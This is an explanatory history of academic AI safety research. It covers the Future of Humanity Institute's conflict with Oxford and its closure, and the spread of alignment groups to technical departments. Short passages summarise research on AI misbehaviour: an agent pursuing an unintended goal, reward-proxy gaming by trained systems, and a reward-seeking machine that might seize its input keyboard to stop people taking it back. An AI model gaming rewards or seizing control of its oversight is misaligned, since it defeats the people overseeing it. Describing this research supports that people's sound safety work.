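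Other critics rejected *Human Compatible* on its merits. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who had written her own book on AI, argued in the *New York Times* in 2019 that a machine could not be superintelligent if it lacked the common sense to understand what people meant. She thought that intelligence could not be neatly separated from a creature's goals and values. Müller and Cannon later raised a similar objection to Bostrom's argument. Russell, though a computer scientist, was open to the same objection because he had adopted Bostrom's premise that intelligence and goals are separable.

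Russell was surprised by how far some colleagues went in rejecting the arguments. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an extract from his book in IEEE Spectrum, criticizes a major report by AI researchers for claiming that superhuman AI was probably impossible. Russell also disputes the view that intelligence has too many dimensions for anything to be smarter than a person. He points out that chimpanzees have better short-term memories than people in some tests, but that this has not helped them control their own future.

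Some researchers accepted alignment as a real question but rejected the existing answers. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) asks why practitioners were not scared, and attributes this to an alignment literature that mixed two kinds of catastrophe, "strategic" and "agnostic", and offered a theory with no limits on where it applied. It then defines a strategic alignment problem, proves that most machine learning methods in use at the time did not have one, and concludes that existing systems were mostly safe from the danger their critics feared. This was still a friendlier response than Etzioni's fellows had given Bostrom, since it treated alignment as a problem that computer scientists could define and prove things about.

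Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who co-wrote that paper, was one of 25 people who published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science* in 2024. The others included Russell, his Berkeley colleagues Abbeel and Dragan, and the machine learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

### Forums and peer review

Some of the distrust was about how the field worked. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the field's epistemic culture, meaning the habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. They studied web forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, and concluded that these activities reinforced one another. A newcomer might learn the arguments on a forum, get career advice from people who accepted them, and then compete for a prize funded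 by the same community.

Researchers in such a community can post ideas quickly and get detailed criticism from people who know the subject well. But outsiders find it hard to tell whether a widely shared conclusion has survived criticism or only circulated among people who already agreed. Peer review does not guarantee that a paper is right, but reviewers at a selective conference usually include people with no stake in the subject. A sceptical machine learning researcher could therefore trust that somebody outside the community had checked a NeurIPS paper, but not a forum post or an FHI technical report.

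Ahmed and colleagues' criticism applies at least partly to both philosophers and computer scientists. CHAI shared funders with FHI, and Rohin Shah's newsletter had the same readers as the forums. CHAI's conference papers reached a second audience with its own standards, but a reviewer could check a theorem about an off switch without considering whether superintelligence was likely. The assumptions that motivated the work still came from the smaller community.

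### Discipline, standing, method and machines

Russell addressed the field as a colleague with a high reputation and a formal research agenda, at about the same time as AI began to improve quickly. Comparing his reception with Bostrom's cannot show which of these factors explains the difference.

Dafoe and Russell list Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among those who had pointed to risks from advanced AI. These were mathematicians and computer scientists of the highest reputation, and Wiener described the problem of misjudged objectives in 1960, but no research field followed. Russell's textbook raised the question in 1994, with little effect for about twenty years. Warnings from respected insiders were evidently not enough to start a field while the machines were weak and there was nothing definite to work on.

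A formal agenda fits the survey record better, because support for Russell's argument rose most between 2016 and 2022, when alignment papers began to appear regularly at the conferences whose authors Grace was polling. However, the surveys did not ask whether respondents had read any of these papers, and Ng and LeCun show that people could understand the technical work and stay unconvinced. The agenda probably did more for researchers who were already mildly interested. Bart Selman of Cornell, one of CHAI's founding collaborators, had called recent progress "both exciting and somewhat concerning" when he answered Müller and Bostrom's poll, according to PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. He was already somewhat concerned before 2016, when a centre and a grant gave him something to join.

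Advances in AI systems seem to have mattered most to some eminent researchers. Bengio has said that he knew the arguments for years but thought human-level AI was decades away, until ChatGPT made him reconsider in 2023. He had already heard the case in technical terms from Russell, a prominent computer scientist, when he took part in the 2019 discussion between Russell and LeCun. The difference by 2023 was the performance of AI systems. Shalev-Shwartz's move from the 2020 paper to the 2024 article also fits this explanation, although he may have had other reasons. LeCun, however, saw the same systems and did not change his mind.

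Etzioni, too, tied his view to what machines could do. In a later article, summarised in the forum post *new article from oren etzioni*, he listed warning signs that human-level AI might be near. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and success at limited versions of the Turing test, and none concerned the profession of the people arguing about AI risk.

Bengio's account and the surveys suggest different conclusions, but they concern different attitudes. Bengio described a sudden conviction that the danger was urgent. Grace's respondents were rating the importance of a research problem, which someone can consider important without being alarmed. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% throughout, even as support for safety research rose by about 20 points. A formal agenda could have made alignment respectable to many researchers without making them more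 afraid, while better AI alarmed a smaller number who already knew the arguments.

The separate effect of an author's discipline on how researchers receive the arguments is still unmeasured. A survey could test it by showing randomly assigned groups of researchers the same paragraph under Russell's name, under Bostrom's, or with no name, but none of the surveys from 2012 to 2025 did this. Adding a version credited to a little-known computer scientist would help separate the effect of profession from that of fame.

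## 2018–2024: Why Oxford's philosophy faculty and its institute parted

By the late 2010s, machine learning researchers were taking AI risk more seriously, and FHI had more money and staff than ever. But its relations with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which employed those staff, broke down over the same years.

Nearly all the detailed evidence about the break comes from FHI's side. Sandberg worked there for most of its existence, and the journalist Tom Ough interviewed many of its former staff. The faculty has published no detailed account, and its chair from 2018 declined to speak to Ough. The dates and sums of money are fairly reliable, but claims about the faculty's motives are mostly guesses by people who had lost their jobs or their institute.

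### From a record grant to a hiring freeze

Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million arrived in 2018, the year the faculty's new chair took over. Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after that. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an earlier magazine version of Ough's account, reports Bostrom saying he wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. Bostrom described a stream of new rules and procedures in those years, meant to "throw sand into the gears".

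In late 2020 FHI lost the right to hire or to raise money. Sandberg says the faculty imposed the freeze, whereas Ough attributes it to the university. If the university ordered it, philosophers deserve less of the blame. FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions to the freeze.

The ban on hiring did more damage than the ban on fundraising, because much of the 2018 grant was still unspent. It also shrank the institute quickly, because FHI employed people on two- or three-year contracts. Suppose 40 people have three-year contracts that end at different times, so about 13 contracts end each year. If the institute extends four of them and hires no one, it loses nine people a year and shrinks to about 22 in two years. FHI's actual headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level by June 2022. Sandberg admits in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a personal essay written as the institute closed, that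 the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

The trouble extended beyond hiring researchers. During the first wave of Covid-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at FHI and wanted to expand it worldwide to warn of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered a grant, but it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the university found it too complicated to accept. Kulveit told Ough that the delays made him worry about how FHI would cope with other fast-moving risks.

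### Looking for a way out

Allan Dafoe's governance group left in 2021. According to Sandberg, it wanted to escape the faculty's restrictions. The group chose to work outside the university, though a politics department would have been the natural choice if it had only needed a more suitable discipline. This suggests that university rules bothered the group at least as much as philosophers' tastes did, although a transfer between departments might also have been hard to arrange.

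FHI's remaining leaders considered letting Bostrom keep control of research while a chief executive ran everything else. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges or following the governance group out of the university, but staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford connection. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was poorly received. A university might understandably resent a donor's advice on how to run its departments.

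FHI probably entered talks about a transfer to physics because it wanted administrators who were used to large grants and large teams of temporary researchers. It had almost no physicists, so it can hardly have expected physicists to be better judges of its work on ethics or AI. The talks failed, and some FHI staff suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotage, but Ough reports no evidence of it.

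### The email, the suspension and the closure

In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to an online mailing list in 1996, when he was 23, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. In it he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur while describing how readers would take the remark. He called the email disgusting and apologised, but some FHI staff disapproved of the apology as well.

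The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated. He could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. His staff told Ough that the university would not discuss the institute's future with them, since that was a matter for the director. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He returned to work, but late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, heard about the institute's closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who needed Hammond's computer back.

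Some critics connected the closure with the email. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* interpreted the closure as Oxford's attempt to back away from two decades of association with the thinking behind Bostrom's remarks. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had played no part, and Oxford has not contradicted him. This denial doesn't settle the matter, because a university might prefer to give a dull reason for an embarrassing decision. But the freeze began more than two years before the email resurfaced, so the email cannot have started the conflict. It may still have lost FHI whatever goodwill remained when the faculty was deciding about the contracts.

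### What Oxford has said

A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The spokesperson praised the institute's contribution to an emerging field and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. The student newspaper Cherwell reported in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* that the university called the decision difficult and thanked the research team.

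Neither statement gives a reason. Bostrom says the university told him privately it was because it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Sandberg similarly complained that the faculty could not handle enough hiring to spend the 2018 grant. The two sides may therefore agree that the institute had become too much for Oxford to administer, but disagree about whose fault that was.

### Posts, papers and philosophy

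A mismatch of disciplines partly explains this. It was difficult to appoint senior people from outside philosophy, and the two bodies also measured success differently. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Because FHI's funders attached fewer conditions to their money, its researchers had less need to publish such papers.

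Bostrom also blamed the way philosophers fill posts. In his caricature, the faculty hires someone to teach ancient philosophy, waits 40 years for that person to retire, and then hires another. He seems to have exaggerated only a little. The faculty's magazine, *Oxford Philosophy 2026* (2026), reports the retirements of Adrian Moore, who became a tutorial fellow at St Hugh's College in 1988, and Bill Mander, who became one at Harris Manchester in 1991. A tutorial fellow teaches a college's undergraduates and does research. Three of the five recent arrivals the magazine reports took posts of this kind.

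Such posts suit a subject whose students will still need to read Aristotle in 2060. But FHI moved from human enhancement to AI safety, then to governance and pandemics, within about 15 years. Its researchers didn't have to teach, so from the faculty's point of view, a new one brought extra paperwork and no help with tutorials.

The subject of AI risk seems to have been less of a problem. One of the new tutorial fellows, Raphaël Millière, had just won a prize for a paper on why current methods of aligning AI with human values are shallow. The faculty has also elected Richard Pettigrew to its chair of logic, and he has published on whether concern for the far future could imply that we should hasten human extinction. These appointments came after FHI had closed, so they are weak evidence about attitudes in 2018. But the faculty was evidently willing to employ people who work on FHI's questions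 when, like these two, they published in philosophy journals and held ordinary philosophy posts.

Many of the quarrels Ough describes were administrative rather than academic. The university reproved FHI staff for using Gmail instead of the university's email system and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly bill. These complaints were not specific to philosophy, and a chemistry department would have objected too. In his essay, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole". He likewise attributes the closure to a poor fit with the "surrounding administrative culture", without mentioning philosophy.

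### FHI's part in the quarrel

In his history, Sandberg admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty, and that it made serious mistakes in messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take them. Bostrom worked mostly at night and, by all the accounts Ough heard, spent little time on relations with the faculty. That protected his research but left few philosophers with a personal reason to defend the institute when it needed help.

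Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to manage FHI before he ran CSER, wrote after the closure that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", usually over matters with little bearing on its intellectual independence. When he arrived in 2011, colleagues regarded the faculty's head administrator as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting the administrator monthly and found that the faculty would allow nearly everything FHI wanted if someone followed the right process. The administrator later worked through a public holiday to solve a visa problem for a researcher's family.

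This is good evidence that a philosophy faculty and FHI could work together, because it comes from someone who helped build the institute and had no obvious reason to flatter Oxford. But FHI was much smaller then, and monthly meetings might not have been enough at its peak.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom as an intellectual leader but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty against Cotton-Barratt's wishes. Bostrom called the letter well-meaning but thought it had set FHI back by about a year. The freeze was already several months old, so Cotton-Barratt was describing one of its causes from the inside, and the leak at most made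 matters worse.

None of this shows that the faculty behaved well. Every former staff member Ough interviewed for the magazine believed that the freeze and related measures were meant to throttle FHI's work. The measures may have had that effect without being intended to, because a faculty short of administrators might stop hiring to catch up.

FHI also had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had made preventing human extinction a high priority. In 2021 FHI moved into a building it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2022 some of its staff travelled to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give large sums to such causes. His business collapsed that autumn and turned out to be a fraud, which embarrassed people connected with him. Like the email, the collapse came too late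 to explain the freeze. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism thought Oxford had long held a grudge against the movement, but another institute in the same faculty had equally strong ties to it and fared differently for several years.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good, using philosophy, economics and psychology. It employed William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy funded both GPI and FHI. GPI replaced its director in 2022, during FHI's freeze, which suggests that these connections alone were not enough to turn the faculty against an institute.

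The Global Priorities Institute's founding director was Hilary Greaves, an Oxford professor of philosophy, according to IAI's *Hilary Greaves*. Her successor, Eva Vivalt, was an economist, which shows that someone from outside philosophy could take a senior role in the faculty. But Vivalt explains in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was on leave from her permanent job at the University of Toronto, where she would continue to teach. CFI in Cambridge similarly relied on senior technical people with posts in Valencia and London.

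The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) also published in journals that philosophers respect. Its website lists papers by its staff in *Ethics*, *Noûs*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. Of the 13 philosophy items listed under risks from AI, five appeared in philosophy journals, and the only conference paper was for a specialist meeting on AI safety. Elliott Thornley developed his approach to the shutdown problem at GPI.

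GPI employed sceptics too. While on its staff, David Thorstad published papers disputing the prospect of runaway machine intelligence and the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Philosophers are used to colleagues attacking one another's premises in print. But Sandberg concedes that FHI may have developed a shared view of the future that needed more constant challenge.

Unlike FHI's programme for research scholars, GPI's programme for young economists led into an established academic career. Its alumni went on to places including MIT, Stanford, Chicago and the London School of Economics.

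The comparison therefore gives some support to the idea that working within recognised disciplines helped. But GPI also had a founding director with standing among Oxford's philosophers, and may have been better at paperwork, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of disciplinary work. Conventional work also didn't make GPI permanent. It closed at the end of July 2025 after seven years, compared with FHI's 19, and gave no reason on its website. GPI may have run short of money or leaders, or the faculty may have wanted it to end, and each possibility would affect the case against the faculty differently.

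A third Oxford centre has done better. The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which hosted FHI in its early years, is now the Uehiro Oxford Institute. The University of Oxford's *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute* names its outgoing and incoming directors, both Oxford professors of philosophy.

### Whether computer scientists would have coped better

A computer science department would have removed some of FHI's difficulties. Its panels could have judged a machine learning researcher's record, and its administrators would have been used to grants that pay for programmers, so Kulveit's software engineers might have seemed less strange. At Oxford, though, the department would still have had to follow the university's rules on pay, contracts and travel.

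Housing FHI in computer science would also have created difficulties. By 2018 FHI employed moral philosophers, political scientists and pandemic experts, and a panel of computer scientists would have been as poorly placed to assess them as philosophers were to assess engineers. If FHI had started in computer science, it might have avoided the conflict only by never hiring such people.

CHAI's experience at Berkeley is a weaker test than it seems, because CHAI needs much less from its host. Its investigators already had professorships when they joined, so Berkeley did not have to create senior posts for them. Its doctoral students come through ordinary admissions, and the university would want to recruit students in AI even without CHAI. Russell had chaired his department and knew how it worked, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative handles some of the administration that the university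 would otherwise do. GPI had a similar advantage, since some of its money from Open Philanthropy came through an outside charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation.

FHI grew by asking a humanities faculty to create dozens of temporary jobs, most of them for people who would never teach its students. A computer science department could probably have tolerated this for longer, because such departments already employ many temporary researchers. But it would still have needed someone at FHI to answer its emails, follow its rules and attend its meetings.

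## 2020–2026: Where alignment took root next, and which explanations fit

While FHI was unable to hire, alignment research spread to other technical departments. New groups began in 2021 and 2022 at Cambridge, MIT and New York University (NYU), and none of their founders had Russell's standing. These groups are a better test than Berkeley of why technical faculty took up the subject, because most of the proposed explanations were based on Berkeley and so already fit it.

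### A group in Cambridge's engineering department

Around the beginning of 2021, David Krueger started a group in Cambridge's engineering department to work on alignment and deep learning (machine learning with large, many-layered networks). He had just written the long 2020 report on AI and human existence with Andrew Critch of CHAI. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *David Krueger*, he says he went into AI because he was worried about its effects on society, especially extinction. He also belongs to CSER, but neither of Cambridge's humanities-led centres hosted his group.

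The group was short of equipment, and in February 2021 a charitable fund awarded it $200,000 for computing. The funder noted in *David Krueger* that the group had fewer than two graphics processors per member, and none of the newest kind. Researchers need these chips to train neural networks. The funder also hoped that a professor with a safety laboratory would produce a steady supply of new researchers.

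Two papers from 2022, both listed in CIFAR's *David Krueger*, show the kind of work he did in these years. In one, for ICML, Lauro Langosco, Krueger and three colleagues trained a program to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin. During training the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. It could still run and jump as well as before, but it was using those skills to pursue a goal the researchers had not intended.

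In a NeurIPS paper, Joar Skalse, Krueger and two colleagues asked when it is safe to train a machine on a stand-in for what people want. Suppose a delivery firm wants parcels to arrive on time and unbroken, and each broken parcel cancels out one that arrives on time. A careful robot delivers 80 on time and breaks none, so it is worth 80. A hasty one delivers 90 on time and breaks 20, so it is worth 70. If the firm rewards only punctuality, it will train its robots to be hasty. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a machine can behave in any way at all, including at random, this can happen with any stand-in, apart from trivial cases, unless the stand-in ranks every possible way of behaving exactly as the true goal does.

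Krueger has since moved to the Université de Montréal, where he earned his master's degree and doctorate. Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, lists him as an assistant professor in the university's department of computer science and operations research. He also holds a research chair, according to Mila's *Professor David Scott Krueger Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair*. Many young professors would accept such an offer, so his move does not show that Cambridge's engineers were unwelcoming. But there is little sign that his group continued in Cambridge after he left. When a group's only professor leaves, current students can finish under another supervisor, but nobody is left to admit new ones.

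### MIT, Oxford and New York

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who trained at CHAI, started his group at MIT when he joined the electrical engineering and computer science department in July 2021. He had earlier taken a master's degree there with two robotics researchers. He is still at MIT, so nobody can yet tell whether the group would survive without him. People have also begun to move from the group to Berkeley. Julian Yocum, whom Hadfield-Menell advised at MIT, became a doctoral student at CHAI in 2024.

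Several groups in Oxford's engineering and computer science departments do alignment research. Jakob Foerster, who joined the engineering department in 2021 and is affiliated with CHAI, studies how programs learn when other programs are learning too. In the same department, Michael Cohen studied machines that plan far ahead as Michael Osborne's doctoral student. If people reward such a machine by typing in a score, its best plan might be to seize the keyboard and stop anyone from taking it back. Cohen worked out conditions under which to expect this and designed idealised machines that would avoid it, including a pessimistic one that ranks each plan by the worst outcome it rates as plausible.

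In Oxford's computer science department, Alessandro Abate worked with Skalse, Russell and others on an ICML paper that Russell lists among CHAI's publications for 2023. The paper examines a problem Ng and Russell encountered in 2000, that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and how much of this ambiguity remains with different kinds of data. Oxford has no equivalent of CHAI, but the work there would not end if any single technical researcher left, and it did not end when FHI closed.

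NYU's Alignment Research Group is the best test of whether a group can outlast its founder. Sam Bowman led it from 2022 to 2024, according to his website. He has a doctorate in linguistics from Stanford and holds posts in linguistics, data science and computer science. In 2022 he went on leave to the AI company Anthropic, where he led a research group. He continued to advise research at NYU but stopped accepting students. In NYU's *Advising and Admissions* he suggested that applicants approach other members of the group.

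This arrangement seems to have worked. In July 2026 Microsoft chose the group for an alliance of universities that test AI systems for weaknesses, and gave it $25,000 to spend as it liked. NYU (2026) listed the group's leaders as Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren. The last two are assistant professors of computer science and data science, so the group still had faculty on site who could take students.

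### Five explanations

The table compares four of the five explanations across five universities. It leaves out control over doctoral places because professors at all five universities had it.

| University | Senior leader | Research that fitted | Outside money at the start | AI companies or safety groups nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, 2016 | Yes | Inverse reinforcement learning | $5.6 million | Many |
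| Stanford, 2016 (no centre) | None came forward | Inverse reinforcement learning | Four project grants | Many |
| Cambridge engineering, 2021 | No | Deep learning | $200,000 | CSER in the city, DeepMind in London |
| MIT, 2021 | No | Robotics | Unclear | Some |
| NYU, 2022 | Mid-career | Language models | Unclear | Some |

By 2021, building an alignment group did not require a senior researcher, since Krueger and Hadfield-Menell were both new assistant professors. It may well have required one in 2016, when fewer machine learning researchers thought the problem was important and working on it would have been riskier for a junior professor. Seniority was not enough by itself. Osborne and Michael Wooldridge both had permanent posts at Oxford in 2015 and knew about the subject, but neither built an alignment group then.

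A department's existing research is hard to rule out as an explanation, because almost any line of research can be made to fit afterwards. In 2016 few people would have picked a linguist's work on sentences as a natural starting point for alignment, but by 2022 it was an obvious one. Stanford had the same method that Berkeley used and did not open a centre. Existing research seems to predict the kind of alignment research a department's members will do much better than whether they will do any.

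The technical departments control their own doctoral places, whereas FHI and Cambridge's humanities-led centres had to rely on other departments for students. This difference does not by itself explain where alignment research took root, because nearly every computer science professor can take doctoral students and very few have used that power to study alignment. Doctoral places are also not strictly necessary for training researchers. Owain Evans, formerly of FHI, now leads an independent research group in the city of Berkeley and mentors people through fellowships that provide money and a desk. Such a fellowship can produce a good researcher, but it does not award the degree that a university would want in a future professor.

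Outside money explains less about where alignment research took root than its prominence at Berkeley suggests. Krueger had already decided what to study when a fund paid for his computers, as Russell had when Open Philanthropy chose him. Microsoft's gift to NYU arrived about four years after the group there began. FHI had far more money than Krueger and mostly spent it on other things. This doesn't show that money is unimportant, because universities usually give new professors some starting funds, and a group with too few computers can do only certain kinds of research.

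Being near companies and safety organisations would have helped Stanford as much as Berkeley, and it can also draw researchers away from a university. CHAI's alumni list includes 15 of its former doctoral students. Five went to Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, five to independent AI safety organisations, and two joined or started other companies. Only three are professors. The other jobs may do more for safety than a university post would, but they don't create new university groups. At NYU, the founder's time went to a company on the other side of the country, so distance does little to prevent such losses.

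Each of the new groups began with someone who already wanted to work on alignment and had an independent post in a technical department. The rest of the department didn't need to care about alignment, as long as it appointed a good machine learning researcher and let them choose their topic. This explanation also fits Berkeley, but it is partly circular, since nobody starts an alignment group without wanting to. It is also based only on groups that exist, so it leaves out people who wanted to start one but couldn't get a post.

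Hadfield-Menell trained at Berkeley, Krueger had written with a CHAI researcher, and Foerster is a CHAI affiliate, so the later cases are not independent of Berkeley. Bowman has no such obvious link, which makes NYU the most useful case for judging whether alignment could spread without CHAI.

Survival seems to depend instead on having several faculty members. The NYU group continued because it had several, whereas Krueger's group in Cambridge had one. CHAI has had several professors from the start. FHI had many senior researchers, but only its director could speak for it to the university.

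### When every group had something to test

NYU's group began the same year ChatGPT came out. By then, researchers had language models to work with, which were widely available and hard to predict, and which plainly didn't always do what people wanted.

People connected with FHI and Berkeley had helped to make language models usable. Ough reports that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, after a period at FHI, helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers of all the major language models use. Christiano had also been a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley. In the usual version of the method, people choose the better of two answers, and a second program learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second program rates highly.

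The second program's rating is a stand-in for what people want, so the language model can score well by giving answers that only look good. Skalse and colleagues' theorem suggests that such gaps between the rating and what people want are nearly unavoidable. Any group with access to a language model can look for them without first designing a robot or building a simulated world, and it can use skills from linguistics, psychology or security. This probably made the host's existing expertise less important than it had been in 2016.

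This explanation is weaker for Krueger's and Hadfield-Menell's groups, which would probably have existed anyway. Both started before ChatGPT, when language models such as GPT-3 existed but most researchers had not yet reorganised their work around them, and Hadfield-Menell's background was in robotics. Alignment had also become more respectable among machine learning researchers by 2022, and this alone might have encouraged somebody like Bowman.

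Language models did not change the host's control over posts and doctoral places, but they made university groups newly dependent on the companies that make the models. A researcher can study a model's answers with little equipment, but learning why it gave them, or training it differently, requires access to its internal settings and often many expensive chips. Krueger's group was already short of chips in 2021, when models were typically far smaller. Bowman gained access to a company's resources by going to work there.

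### What the publication counts include

If technical faculty took up AI safety wherever there were enough machine learning researchers, publication counts should follow department size more closely than the history of centres. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates how many English-language articles on AI safety each institution produced between 2019 and 2024. The last column below counts articles in a shorter list, which seems to cover roughly the most-cited tenth.

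| University | Articles | Citations per article | Articles among the most cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 90.3 | 126 |
| MIT | 452 | 73.5 | 86 |
| Stanford | 445 | 71.1 | 93 |
| Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | 87 |
| Oxford | at most 326 | – | at most 73 |
| Cambridge | at most 326 | – | at most 73 |

The figures for Oxford and Cambridge are upper limits because neither university is among the ten institutions with the most articles, and the tenth, Microsoft, had 326. China's Tsinghua University came second overall, with 588.

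Carnegie Mellon leads by a wide margin, although it had no well-known alignment centre in 2016. Stanford is also ahead of Berkeley. About a fifth of the articles from each of the four American universities are in the most-cited group, so there is no sign that CHAI made Berkeley's work as a whole unusually influential.

However, ETO's definition is deliberately broad. It covers research on making AI systems do their intended jobs with few harmful side effects once people use them. This includes alignment, but also work on biased data, explaining programs' decisions, and keeping programs accurate when their surroundings change. An engineer who stops a medical scanner from failing in a new hospital could qualify without having thought about superintelligence, so large departments with many such engineers will do well.

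The definition also leaves out much of what Oxford and Cambridge wrote. It normally excludes research agendas, surveys of AI researchers and arguments about what is ethical, and it is less likely to include work on public policy. An article arguing that utilitarianism is the best moral theory for AI developers probably would not count, but one on how to make a machine follow utilitarian values probably would. By these rules, FHI work such as *TruthfulQA* should count, but Dafoe's research agenda and Grace's survey should not.

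The totals are also estimates because of how ETO identified safety research. Its staff first labelled a sample of articles by hand, then wrote simple rules based on keywords and other clues. They kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it picked out were correct. They used the rules to roughly label a much larger set of articles, then trained a program on that set to classify the rest. Small differences, such as the seven-article gap between MIT and Stanford, therefore mean little.

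Country totals fit the idea that the subject no longer depends on a few pioneers. Between 2019 and 2024, ETO's count grew by 66% in the United States, 119% in Britain, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. But ETO's definition is so broad that the general growth of machine learning could explain much of this increase, without any new interest in alignment.

### Philosophers with programmers

Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus founded the Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab) in 2024, within five months of FHI's closure. He had been on the university's faculty for more than a decade and has a joint doctorate in philosophy and neuroscience. The Cosmos Institute, founded by the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord, funded the lab, according to Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024). Koralus became the first McCord Professor of Philosophy and AI.

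The laboratory aims to turn philosophical ideas into working software that anyone can use and adapt. *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*, from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, compares this to the common path from philosophy into law. The laboratory recruits from philosophy and engineering, and includes graduate students and people with long careers in industry, according to *Philosophy to code*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI. The institute, which opened in 2021 with a large donation, directly houses the laboratory.

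The laboratory's stated concerns are human reason, agency and flourishing, and extinction isn't prominent among them, so it would be wrong to call it a successor to FHI. But its existence is evidence against the view that Oxford's philosophers would not tolerate programmers, outside money or an unusual plan. It differs from FHI most obviously in that its director already had a secure place in the faculty, and that an institute built for this kind of work sits between the laboratory and the faculty. It is also much smaller than FHI was at its peak, and it is not yet known how many temporary posts its hosts would create.

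At Carnegie Mellon, Atoosa Kasirzadeh holds a joint post in philosophy and in a department that studies software and society. For a joint post, each department can judge the part of a candidate's work that it understands, which would have removed one of FHI's main difficulties with senior appointments, but the candidate has to satisfy both. On the technical side, Carnegie Mellon has also hired Andrea Bajcsy, whom CHAI lists among its recent graduates, as a professor.

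Elsewhere, philosophers run their own AI groups or teach alongside computer scientists. The AI & Humanity Lab at the University of Hong Kong describes its work as interdisciplinary and based in philosophy, and co-hosted a 2026 summer school in Venice on reasoning and agency in AI. At Berkeley, the philosopher Niko Kolodny, a CHAI affiliate, designed a course on the moral questions of data science for students of both subjects.

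Ordinary philosophy journals now publish on the subject too. *Philosophical Studies* has published Elliott Thornley's work on the shutdown problem, David Thorstad's objections to the idea of runaway machine intelligence, and a paper by Kasirzadeh that distinguishes two ways AI could bring about an existential catastrophe. One is the sudden takeover that Bostrom described. The other is an accumulation of smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and the loss of trust in institutions, which weaken a society until it cannot recover from a crisis it would once have survived. If the second is a serious possibility, researchers who study AI's present harms are also working on existential risk.

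### Where safety and ethics research meet

Researchers who study present harms and those who study future catastrophes have mostly formed separate communities, which often call themselves AI ethics and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers on ethics with 1,780 on safety. They looked for problems that both groups already study, because they thought people could cooperate on these without first settling their disagreements about values.

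The ethics papers came from two specialist conferences, AIES and FAccT, and went back to 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended an earlier collection with papers up to July 2025 from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. The 35 laboratories include FHI, CSER, CHAI and companies such as OpenAI. A program converted each title and abstract into numbers that represented its meaning, then measured how similar the two collections were in each year. One of the two researchers then read all 3,550 titles and abstracts in random order and gave each paper up to three labels for the risks it dealt with and the remedies it proposed.

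Ethics papers more often mention injustice, facial recognition and ways to challenge a decision, while safety papers more often mention catastrophic risks, hidden backdoors and the internal workings of networks. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, but safety researchers almost never do.

But ethics and safety researchers share several problems. Both want to explain what AI systems do, although ethics researchers mainly want someone to be accountable after a failure and safety researchers want to prevent it. Both distrust badly designed benchmarks, worry about weak governance, and study systems that fail when conditions change. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the overlap in methods for learning human values perhaps the most striking. Safety researchers use inverse reinforcement learning, among other methods, and ethics researchers ask varied groups of people what they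 want. Berkeley's computer scientists built their centre on this subject, which is also one of the best for the two communities to work on together.

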